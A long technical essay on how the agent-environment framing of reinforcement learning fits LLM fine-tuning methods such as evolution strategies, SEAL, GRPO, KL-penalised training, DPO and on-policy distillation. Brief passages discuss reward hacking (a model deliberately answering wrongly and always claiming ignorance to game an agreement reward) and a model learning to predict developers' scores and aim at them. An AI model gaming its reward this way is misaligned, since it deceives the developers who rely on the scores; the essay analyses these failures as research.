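Earlier work used 10,000 draws or more per update for models with a few million weights. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) show that for much of training, the success of 30 draws does not come from the update moving towards perturbed models that are better than the original. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Partway through, all 30 perturbed models scored below the unperturbed one at nearly every iteration, yet the unperturbed model kept improving.

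The one-weight example shows how this can happen. If the unperturbed model scores 0.40, the draws that scored 0.34 and 0.28 are both worse. Their difference still gives a slope of +0.3, and a small enough step in that direction raises the reward. If the reward is a quadratic curve through the three points, a step of 0.01 raises it to about 0.402, while the full step of 0.1 overshoots the peak and lowers it to 0.34.

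With billions of weights, random changes of a given σ all have almost exactly the same length. If moving that far reduces the reward by about the same amount in every direction, subtracting the mean removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between directions. Averaging then reduces the noise. In a simplified model with a linear reward, Dailey and colleagues find that the update moves, on average, a distance α along the true gradient and about α√(d/N) in irrelevant directions, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of draws. For 7 billion weights and 30 draws, the irrelevant part is about 15,000 times longer than the useful part.

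Each single perturbation is worse than the averaged update. With the paper's settings of σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, a single perturbation has a length of about 84, while the averaged update has a length of about 7.6. The reward lost to curvature grows with the square of the length, so this loss is about 120 times smaller for the update, which still moves consistently in the useful direction.

Two experiments support this account. Reducing σ to 0.0001 or 0.00025 produced perturbed models that sometimes beat the original, but training progressed much less. When Dailey and colleagues used only the best of the 30 perturbations, shrunk to the size of a normal update, the model improved less than it did with the average. The best action in an ES batch is therefore not a good one to imitate, and a trainer who judges a run by whether any perturbed model beats the current one may stop it too early.

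### Forgetting

The irrelevant part of each update stays in the weights. To measure the harm this might do, Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. ES had nearly finished learning Countdown after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times further than GRPO had.

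Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. If the irrelevant parts of successive updates are independent, their total length after T iterations is

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\approx\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

The ES run had about 4 billion weights, 30 draws and α = 0.00075. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. The corresponding distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.84. ES would therefore move almost as far if the rewards were random numbers, so a large distance is not itself a sign of learning.

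Distance in weight space is not a reliable measure of damage either. After training on four tasks in turn, the ES model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model gained 0.8. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Models with weights partway between the two performed about as well as either one, so much of the distance between them seems to be harmless.

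With 300 iterations per task, training with ES on later tasks reduced performance on earlier ones, while with 100 it was about as stable as GRPO. The formula suggests that the drift can be limited by ending training once the new task stops improving, or by using more draws. Four times as many draws would halve the distance, but each iteration would take four times as much compute.

By contrast, Qiu and colleagues had found that ES moved a model less far from its original behaviour than GRPO did. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward based only on length. ES reached a mean reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model, while a GRPO run with a similar reward, 0.911, had a divergence of 1.59. With a weak KL penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. This never happened in their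 ES runs, which used no penalty. Hoy and colleagues also found slightly less divergence for ES on the first task they trained, but more spillover to other tasks over the whole sequence. On average, the divergence on untrained tasks was 53 per cent of that on the trained task for ES and 23 per cent for GRPO, with large differences between random seeds.

### Rewarding a whole model

Because an ES reward attaches to a set of weights, it can depend on several answers from separate conversations. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use this to train models to recognize what they know. Each perturbed model answers a factual question in one context and says in another whether it knows the answer. The two answers earn a joint reward:

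| Factual answer | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

Park and colleagues measure the result with d′, which compares how often a model claims knowledge when it is right and when it is wrong. A score of zero means the claims carry no information. The d′ of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and its factual accuracy from 35.7 to 51.2 per cent.

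They argue that ES suits this objective because backpropagation cannot compute gradients across separate runs of a model. That limitation applies to differentiating the reward directly. ES is convenient here, but a policy gradient would also work because it doesn't require the reward's derivative. A trainer could sample both answers and multiply the sum of their log-probability gradients by the joint reward.

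Park and colleagues rejected a simpler reward based only on agreement between the two answers, because a model could maximize it by answering wrongly on purpose and always claiming ignorance. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES resists reward hacking because it optimizes a whole neighbourhood of weights, but this strategy does not depend on a precise setting of the weights, so averaging over a neighbourhood would not prevent it.

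### Perturbed weights, token updates

ESRL (Evolution Strategy Reinforcement Learning) combines random changes to a model's weights with an ordinary update on text. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* for models that learn from questions without known answers. ESRL makes N perturbed versions of a saved copy of the model and samples one response to each question from each version. Responses that agree with the majority answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. ESRL converts these rewards into GRPO's group advantages and uses the advantages to weight the token log-probabilities of the model being trained. After a fixed number of questions, it replaces the saved copy with the current model.

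The program samples both weights and tokens, but only the tokens' log-probabilities appear in the loss. If the action is whatever has its log-probability in the loss, then the response is the action, and the perturbations serve to make the responses more varied, as a higher sampling temperature would. The models that generate the responses differ from the one being trained, but the loss has no importance ratio to correct for this. The gradient is therefore not the trained model's policy gradient, even on the first question.

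The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and medicine. TTRL also uses majority votes but samples every response from the current model.

| Model | Before | TTRL | ES | ESRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.1 | 31.7 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | 54.8 | 49.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.1 | 35.5 | 30.8 | 38.3 |

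When Hao and colleagues trained the smallest model on three subjects in turn, it also retained more of its earlier learning with ESRL than with the other methods. The varied samples may well help, since a model that learns from its own majority vote can reinforce its mistakes. However, the 8-billion-parameter model's score of exactly 100 on ARC-Challenge, a science test, needs checking, because no other method exceeded 92.5. Without that benchmark, ESRL's lead over TTRL at this model size falls from 2.2 points to 1.5.

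### SEAL: writing the data for an update

In SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, a model influences its next weights by writing text. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this text a *self-edit*. In their main experiment, the aim is for the model to learn the facts in a passage well enough to answer questions without seeing it. Training works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which is the self-edit.
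2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on these statements, using LoRA to keep the update small.
3. The changed copy answers questions about the passage, which is no longer in its context. Its accuracy is the reward.
4. The program repeats this for five self-edits per passage, each with three random seeds, and keeps the best one.
5. It discards the changed copies and fine-tunes the original model to write self-edits like the best ones.

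The action is the self-edit, because the model samples the self-edit's tokens and the last step makes those tokens more probable. The first weight update, in step 2, is part of the environment, which turns the text into new weights and the new weights into a score. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself, but notes that SEAL and the paper's own experiments both fix the update method and let the model choose only data and settings.

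The reward depends on the weights as well as the text, since the same notes may help one version of the model and not another. Zweiger and colleagues therefore define the state as the passage together with the current weights, although the model reads only the passage. If r(e, θ) is the reward for self-edit e at weights θ, the full gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi_\theta}[r(e,\theta)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(e,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(e)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r(e,\theta)\big]$$

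SEAL uses only the part of the gradient that makes useful self-edits more likely. It omits the part that would change the model so that it learned more from the same self-edit. Computing that part would require differentiating through the fine-tuning and the scoring.

The dependence on θ also makes old samples harder to reuse. An importance ratio corrects for a change in the probability of writing a self-edit, but not for a change in how much that self-edit would help. Zweiger and colleagues therefore scored every self-edit with the current model. They tried PPO and GRPO but found training unstable, so they fine-tuned on the best samples instead.

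The passages came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and the model was Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how accurately the model answered questions without the passage, after it was updated on one passage or on 200 together.

| Data for the update | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
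| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning gave SEAL's implications an advantage over the untrained model's of 7.3 points for one passage and 2.8 points for 200. Part of this gain may come from longer self-edits, since Zweiger and colleagues found that prompting for more length also helped. Reinforcement learning added a similar margin on top of that prompting.

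In a second experiment, the self-edit was a choice of settings. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model received examples of a visual puzzle from the ARC benchmark and chose the learning rate, the number of training passes, which tokens to train on and how to vary the examples. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent. With examples in the prompt and no weight update, the model solved none of the puzzles. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings.

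SEAL takes a lot of compute because every reward requires a separate fine-tuning run. Scoring one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. One round on SQuAD needed 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 runs, which took about six hours on two H100 processors. The experiment used two rounds.

The training treats each self-edit as a one-step problem. It discards the changed weights after scoring them, so a self-edit never affects the state in which the model writes the next one. When Zweiger and colleagues instead kept each update and moved on to a new passage, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. The reward didn't penalize this decline because its questions covered only the current passage. A trainer who wants lasting updates would have to treat the sequence of self-edits as an MDP, or at least add questions about earlier passages to the reward.

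### Does the model receive the reward?

In PPO and GRPO, the model has even less influence over the update, because a fixed algorithm computes it from the scores. The update is not an action, because it isn't sampled from a trained distribution and the loss contains no log-probability for it. People still describe this kind of training as a model acting to get reward.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) argues that this description is misleading because the model never receives the score. On this view, reward selects parameters, much as a breeder might keep only the dogs that sit, without ever giving them a biscuit. Ringer contrasts this with a dog that learns to sit for biscuits.

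Ringer uses the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the trained program still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the first over the second.

This correctly describes the standard training loop, but it doesn't have to hold for every setup. A comment under the post points out that a program could also give the reward to the model as input. A coding agent that runs the tests it will be scored on already comes close to this.

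A model that never sees its reward could still learn the goal "get more reward", so Ringer goes too far in inferring that it couldn't. A student can aim for a high mark in an exam without ever learning the result. Similarly, a language model that has read about how developers score models could learn to predict the score and choose its responses accordingly. CoinRun supports only the weaker claim that reward doesn't determine which goal, if any, a model learns.

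The breeding analogy is also loose. GRPO repeatedly adjusts one model rather than choosing among several. ES comes closer because it scores a population of models, but it averages them instead of keeping the best, and it can produce a better model even when all of them are worse than their parent.

### The model or the training algorithm as the agent

The word "agent" is also disputed. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, Turner recommends calling the trained system, together with its sampling method, a policy, because "agent" suggests planning and goals that a given network may or may not have. Researchers adopted the word long before modern networks existed, so it isn't evidence of how these networks work. Turner thinks reinforcement learning may direct a pretrained model's abilities towards pursuing goals, but treats this as a question for experiments.

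The advice suits most of the methods covered so far, with two exceptions. In ES, the policy is the distribution over weights, so calling the language model "the policy" would misidentify the action. And when two copies of a model play against each other, there are two players but only one policy, so "player" and "policy" are not interchangeable.

A commenter on Turner's post accepts part of this argument but says it goes too far. The commenter proposes two definitions of an agent. The first is a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal and carries out the plans. The second is a system that pursues a goal effectively in an unknown environment, and so does well in many different ones. The commenter argues that the learning algorithm together with its training procedure fits both definitions better than the trained policy does.

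GRPO fits the first definition poorly. It has no explicit model of the environment, and its trained policy is a "plan" only in a loose sense. Even according to the reply, the case is less clear for algorithms that don't learn such a model.

The second definition gives a clearer test, which is to change the task and see what adapts. In SEAL's puzzle experiment, the Llama model with fixed weights solved none of the puzzles from examples in its prompt, but the same model with a fine-tuning program attached often did, so the adapting system was the model plus the procedure that updates it. The result could be different for a model that learns a new task from its context alone, which is why the reply makes the policy's status depend on whether it can do this. The distinction between the policy and the training procedure also weakens when learning continues during use, as ESRL is meant to allow,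 because the two then run as one system.

Standard theory gives no basis for choosing between these definitions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the field focuses on modelling environments rather than agents, and treats learning as finding a solution rather than as continual adaptation. An MDP doesn't specify what kind of system chooses the actions, so calling the whole training system the agent is consistent with the mathematics, but doing so doesn't make the optimizer's update an action.

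## Fine-tuning methods that the agent-environment account fits poorly

Some researchers doubt that the reinforcement learning account fits even GRPO. In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO on questions with checkable answers amounts to supervised fine-tuning. They trace this to two assumptions in the usual MDP:

1. The state is only the sequence of tokens chosen so far.
2. The reward arrives at the end, and the trainer divides the credit for it equally among the tokens.

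Under these assumptions, they say, the MDP degenerates into a contextual bandit. Writing tokens only assembles the response, which is the one real choice.

They then simplify the GRPO objective in four steps. They drop the KL penalty and assume that every importance ratio stays inside the clipping range. They take the advantage outside the sum over tokens, because every token in a response has the same one. And since the rewards are 0 or 1, all correct responses to a prompt share one advantage, A⁺, and all incorrect ones share another, A⁻. With the division by length folded into the weights, the gradient is

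$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\Big(A^+\sum_{\text{correct}}\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+A^-\sum_{\text{incorrect}}\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\Big]$$

This raises the likelihood of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. To test the equivalence, Samineni and colleagues trained models with fixed weights in place of advantages. They sampled five responses per question, discarded questions where all five were correct or all five were incorrect, and gave correct responses a weight of 0.5 and incorrect ones −0.5. They call this method filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

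| Training | GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GSM8K, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.67 | 0.09 | 65.27 |
| GRPO | 78.24 | 71.43 | 92.1 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 76.87 | 70.82 | – |
| Filtered, correct and incorrect responses | 76.37 | 65.89 | 91.5 |
| Filtered, correct responses only | 74.98 | 53.57 | – |
| Filtered, incorrect responses only | 76.04 | 0.00 | – |

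With about 1,000 test questions, the gap of 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B could easily be due to chance. The gap of 5.5 points on Countdown is more than twice its standard error, so those two trained models probably do differ. The gap did not recur with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where GRPO scored 37.73 and filtering scored 37.86. The claim of similar performance is therefore fairly well supported, at least on these two tasks.

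### What the reduction needs

Only the third step of the algebra assumes that every token gets equal credit. If each token had its own advantage, the result would still be a weighted sum of log-likelihood gradients, but with a different weight for each token. Every policy gradient, including PPO's, has this form. The algebra never uses the assumption that the state is the text so far, so each line would be the same if the state were a chess position or the angles of a robot's joints.

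Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, shows why "collapse" is the wrong word. The same move from the same position always has the same result, so if the only reward is 1 for solving the puzzle, a list of moves fixes the outcome and could be called a single choice in a bandit problem. GRPO on Sokoban reduces to filtered supervised training exactly as it does on text. But some Sokoban positions are hopeless and others are nearly solved, and a method that estimates their values can use those differences, as VinePPO does with unfinished maths solutions. The trainer chooses to divide credit equally, since nothing in the problem requires it.

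Signed log-likelihood training on fresh samples is also REINFORCE under another name. Weights of +0.5 and −0.5 are simply R − 0.5, the reward minus a constant baseline. Training on correct responses alone is REINFORCE with no baseline, and training on incorrect ones alone is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. In the toy model, where only "ab" earns a reward, all of them have the same average gradient for the log-odds of a as the first token:

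| Weight if correct | Weight if incorrect | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.178 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.046 |
| +0.7 | −0.3 | 0.12 | 0.026 |

The averages agree because a constant baseline does not change the expected gradient. For the same reason, any weights that depend only on which responses in the group were correct give the right direction for that prompt, as long as correct responses get more weight on average. With fresh samples and no division by length, GRPO and the filtered method therefore differ only in how much weight they give each prompt, which would explain their similar scores.

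Training can differ even when the averages are equal. Training on only incorrect responses produced a score of zero on Countdown, where the untrained model solved fewer than one problem in a thousand. Making a few failed attempts less likely shifts probability to other responses, but gives almost no information about which of those are correct.

The equivalence runs in both directions, so it is just as accurate to call filtered fine-tuning reinforcement learning. It differs from ordinary supervised learning because the current model writes the responses. Samineni and colleagues keep this feature in their method, along with importance ratios and clipping. Their more defensible claim, which seems right for GRPO, is that the gains come from sampling responses and checking them rather than from working out which tokens deserved the credit.

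Two of their further conclusions don't follow. They suggest that such training may only refine abilities the model already has, but the same algebra would describe GRPO on a network that starts with no abilities. They also argue that the equivalence explains why random rewards can improve some Qwen models, because it shows that advantage estimates are inessential. But the filtered method still needs a checker to identify correct answers, and random rewards contain no information about correctness.

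### Replacing the text history with a compact state

The first assumption can still matter for learning, even though the algebra doesn't use it. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) keep GRPO and the single final reward but change what the model sees before each action.

The first example is a combination lock with ten positions and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. One given the list of past actions had still not reached the goal after 800,000, because there are only ten positions but a huge number of possible histories.

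The main experiments use Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. The model makes one move at a time. One version receives the starting board and the moves so far, another receives every past board and move, and a third receives only the current board. During training the puzzle program supplies the boards, and at test time a second language model predicts them. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over 128 attempts per puzzle.

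| What the model sees | Sudoku, Qwen3-4B | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B | Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Futoshiki, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| All boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

Strictly speaking, the list of moves is already a Markov state, because the starting board and the moves determine the current board. All three versions therefore have enough information to play perfectly. But many different histories lead to the same board, and a model has to learn that they are equivalent unless it is shown the current board.

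To separate this from the problem of credit assignment, Yuan and Xie also trained both versions with the exact optimal advantage of every move, computed by a program. The version that sees the board still did better in all six comparisons, for example scoring 64.8 against 54.8 on Futoshiki with Qwen3-4B. But 54.8 is far above the 0.1 that the same model scored when trained with one final reward. The comparison isn't exact because these runs skipped a supervised warm-up stage, but poor credit assignment probably explains much of the original gap on that puzzle.

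Yuan and Xie argue that a compact state lets reinforcement learning go beyond what the model could already do. The best evidence comes from Futoshiki puzzles. Training raised the share that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 128 attempts from 11 to 85 per cent when the model was given the board, but only from 5 to 7 per cent when it was given just the moves. Sudoku left little room for such a gain, because the warmed-up models already solved nearly every puzzle at least once.

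Their theory supports the same conclusion but is a worst-case argument. The bound for learning from histories depends on how well the policy covers the possible action sequences, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps H. The bound for learning from states depends only on the states, plus a penalty of 2H³ε if the program that predicts the next state is wrong with probability ε. For 20 moves the penalty is 16,000ε, so an error rate of one in 10,000 adds 1.6, which is more than the whole reward for solving a puzzle.

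The largest limitation is that the models had to output each move without reasoning. Yuan and Xie imposed this restriction because a model allowed to reason often writes out the future boards itself. Such a model can produce its own compact state as text, and the experiment does not measure how much ordinary reasoning training loses by using the history.

The result is awkward for the argument of *RL in Name Only*. All three versions have deterministic transitions, one final reward and equal credit, so all three should count as degenerate bandits. The same label would then cover success rates of both 0.1 per cent and 75 per cent.

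### Fine-tuning as inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, raise a different objection, which concerns the goal of training. Pure reward maximization does not favor varied outputs. Abel and colleagues note that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. This is harmless for a decision-maker, but a language model is supposed to represent a range of good texts, and a policy that puts all its probability on the single best response has lost that range. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

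A KL penalty prevents it. The best policy under the penalty is the reference model reweighted by e^(r/β), as derived earlier. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. Training then approximates a known target distribution, which statisticians call variational inference.

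This view separates the choice of target from the choice of how to reach it, which reward maximization combines. Suppose a developer wants the toy model never to write "bb" but otherwise to behave as before. The target is the original distribution with "bb" removed, so "aa" and "ab" each get 0.30/0.96 = 0.31 and "ba" gets 0.375. The developer could train the model towards this target, or leave the weights unchanged, discard every "bb" and sample again. A reward of 1 for anything except "bb" doesn't specify the target, since a model that always writes "aa" also earns the maximum.

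Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning. They argue that maximizing reward without also minimizing divergence from a target distribution leads to degenerate text, as researchers had observed in translation, summarization and dialogue, and that minimizing a divergence works without reinforcement learning. Generative Distributional Control, for example, gets results comparable with KL-penalized training but minimizes KL(π*‖π) instead of KL(π‖π*). That objective averages over samples from the target rather than the policy, so it is not an expected reward.

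The first half looks weaker now than it did in 2022. In the results above, removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on Countdown. The text did not become useless, though some collapse may have gone unnoticed because accuracy does not measure variety. The second half shows that reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this kind of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that KL-penalized training is something other than reinforcement learning, because the two descriptions have the same objective and produce the same updates. The Bayesian description is useful because it explains why the penalty has the form it does.

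It also has gaps, some of which Korbak and colleagues list. It does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one well-known set of experiments, and it gives little guidance on choosing settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that developers can also limit the divergence by stopping training early, often with much the same effect as an explicit penalty, but doubts that the formal result covers this case.

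Models that interact with outside systems are harder still to fit into this picture. When a language model answers alone, it samples everything in the response, so training can in principle match the target exactly. A search agent samples only its own turns. Take the agent from earlier, whose searches return a useful page 70 per cent of the time and which then answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent after a useless page. Reweighting complete transcripts by e^r, with β = 1, gives useful pages a probability of

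$$\frac{0.7(0.9e+0.1)}{0.7(0.9e+0.1)+0.3(0.2e+0.8)}=0.82$$

No policy can reach this target, because the search engine will still succeed 70 per cent of the time. The divergence from the posterior therefore can't fall to zero, and the best policy is no longer simply the posterior.

Whether collapse onto a few outputs is a fault depends on whether the model is meant to act or to represent a distribution of texts. An agent choosing a command usually needs the best one it can find, and a spread of plausible commands is useful mainly for exploration. A developer who wants ten different answers could include variety in the reward.

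### One model as policy, reward and transition

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, go further and place the whole MDP inside the language model. The model is the policy because it samples the tokens. It is also the simulator, since appending its own tokens is all that a transition requires. And its log-probabilities serve as the reward function:

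$$R_\phi(s,a)=\log\pi_\phi(a\mid s)$$

Their algorithm, Inclusive Learning From Human Feedback (ILHF), samples two responses and asks a person which is better. It then adjusts the weights so that

$$\frac{\pi_\phi(y_A\mid x)}{\pi_\phi(y_A\mid x)+\pi_\phi(y_B\mid x)}$$

matches the frequency with which people prefer y_A. If two-thirds of people prefer y_A, the model should write it twice as often as y_B. The loss is the same as DPO's with β = 1 and no reference model, except that the model being trained supplies the pairs.

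The simplest experiment has one prompt and two possible responses, −1 and 1. The pretrained model chooses −1 with probability 0.77, and the goal is to match a population in which two-thirds favour −1. ILHF reached this distribution. REINFORCE with a KL penalty failed at every penalty strength Xu and colleagues tried. The more popular response gets the higher reward, so by the formula for the best penalized policy, its probability can only rise from 0.77, away from the target of 0.67. A stronger penalty only keeps it closer to 0.77.

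The chosen reward causes this failure, not reinforcement learning as such. With β = 1, the same penalized training would reach the target if the rewards were log(0.667/0.77) = −0.14 for response −1 and log(0.333/0.23) = +0.37 for response 1. The less popular response needs the higher reward because the pretrained model gives it too low a probability. ILHF makes the right correction without anyone having to compute it.

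In a second experiment with two-token vocabularies and longer responses, ILHF again approached the ideal distribution while REINFORCE moved away from it. Learning was faster when Xu and colleagues trained a group of models and let a randomly chosen one write each pair. All responses had the same length, so the experiments didn't test how ILHF would handle the lower total probability of longer text. Xu and colleagues describe the tests as deliberately simple and leave larger models to later work.

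Calling the log-probability a reward can be misleading. A model trained to maximize its own average log-probability would become deterministic, since that average is highest when one response has all the probability. ILHF instead fits the log-probabilities to people's choices, as one would fit a reward model, and then samples from the result. The roles of reward and policy coincide only in a special sense. If one froze the reward at log π_φ and added an entropy bonus of equal weight, the best policy would be π_φ itself.

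There is also still a boundary between agent and environment. The person who compares the responses and the source of prompts are both outside the model, and by Sutton and Barto's rule they are parts of the environment because the model cannot change them at will. Xu and colleagues remove only the separate reward model.

### Four methods and the five questions

The five questions used earlier to identify the action can also show where the agent-environment account stops fitting. In each of the following methods, nothing outside the model replies before the response ends, so the table covers only the first four questions.

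| Method | Drawn at random | Log-probability in the loss | Importance ratio | What gets a score | Term that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline preference training | Nothing from the trained model | Two stored responses | None | A pair of responses | Policy |
| On-policy distillation | The student's tokens | The same tokens | Per token, if the trainer reuses samples | Each token | Reward |
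| Recontextualization | A response to one prompt | The same response after another prompt | Depends on the prompt in the denominator | The response | State |
| Diffusion language models | Tokens for masked positions, sometimes also the positions | One unmasking step, or a bound for the response | Per step | The finished response | Action |

### Offline preference training

DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset of response pairs and samples nothing from the model being trained, so that model does not act as a policy. The stored responses can still be called actions, but they are the actions of the person or model that wrote them. DPO computes an implied reward from the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's. This ratio resembles an importance ratio but does not correct for differences in sampling.

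This matters because the model gets no feedback on its own behaviour. Suppose the file for the toy model contains only comparisons of "ab" with "aa". Both responses begin with a, so the first token's probability cancels from the loss. If training adjusts the log-odds at each position separately, it can make b certain after a, but the model will still begin with b 40 per cent of the time and get no reward. Its expected reward therefore can't exceed 0.6. REINFORCE would sample the failures that begin with b and make a more likely as the first token. A real network shares weights between positions, so DPO might also change the first token's probability, but no comparison in the file would determine the direction of the change.

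### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In the on-policy version, the student writes the response and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student determines which prefixes receive supervision, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities at those prefixes. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports matching the reasoning results of reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost.

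As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the company's method gives each sampled token the reward

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where π_T is the teacher. The reward is positive if the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does. The first four questions all have the answer "token", which makes this a purer token-level method than GRPO.

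The reward fits the account badly. In an MDP, the reward depends on the state and action, but r_t also depends on the student's weights. Suppose the teacher gives the token *a* a probability of 0.8 in the first position. When the student's probability is 0.6, the reward for choosing *a* is log(0.8/0.6) = +0.29. At 0.8 the reward is zero, and at 0.9 it is −0.12, although the state and token are the same. A student that kept maximizing the original reward would always write *a*, but because the reward changes with the weights, the student stops at 0.8.

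Trainers deal with this by treating the log-ratio as a constant when they compute the gradient. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes this as standard practice, and *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) proves that it is exact at a single position. The same argument applies to the KL penalty in ordinary training, which depends on the weights in the same way. On-policy distillation is in effect KL-penalized training with the teacher as the reference model and no task reward.

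*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reduces the reward to its sign. A token gets +1 if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's and −1 if it is lower. The result is signed log-likelihood training on fresh samples, which is close to the filtered fine-tuning in *RL in Name Only*, except that a teacher sets the sign for each token instead of a checker setting it for the whole response. For the first token above, the average gradient on the log-odds of a would be 0.48 with signs and 0.24 with log-ratios. The log-ratios shrink as the student's probability approaches the teacher's, while the signs stay the same until the student's probability passes the teacher's.

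Crediting a token only with its own reward r_t also ignores the later prefixes it leads to. This makes no difference to the optimum when there is one teacher that the student can copy perfectly, but a theorem in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) implies that it does when there are several. Suppose two equally weighted teachers both give *a* and *b* equal probability as the first token. After *a*, both teachers again give the two tokens equal probability. After *b*, one teacher gives *a* a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Matching the first token alone would leave the student choosing *a* first with probability 0.5. The distribution with the lowest average divergence over whole responses begins with *a* 62.5 per cent of the time, because the student can match both teachers after *a*. For the student to learn this, the trainer has to credit the first token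 with the second token's reward as well, as in any other MDP.

### Sampling with one prompt and training with another

In recontextualization, the model writes a response to one prompt, x, and the trainer computes the loss as though the model had answered a different prompt, x′. For example, a developer might sample responses with an instruction not to cheat on a coding test, then train on them with that instruction removed, hoping the model will still behave honestly without it.

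The agent-environment account fits poorly here because the state changes between sampling and training. The model chose its tokens in state x, but the loss adjusts their probabilities in state x′. This mismatch is the purpose of the method, but it also occurs by accident when a pipeline re-encodes text or edits an agent's context.

In a one-token example of the effect, the model writes a with probability 0.6 after x and 0.2 after x′. The entries below are average gradients for the log-odds of a after x′.

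| Training | Reward of 1 for a only | Reward of 1 for every response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary REINFORCE on x′ | 0.16 | 0 |
| Sample with x, train with x′, no baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| The same, with the mean reward as baseline | 0.24 | 0 |
| The same, with an importance ratio but no baseline | 0.16 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the gradient moves the model's behaviour after x′ towards its behaviour after x even when every response earns the same reward. That part of the update is supervised imitation, and subtracting the mean reward removes it in this example. A baseline therefore changes the expected gradient here, unlike in ordinary REINFORCE.

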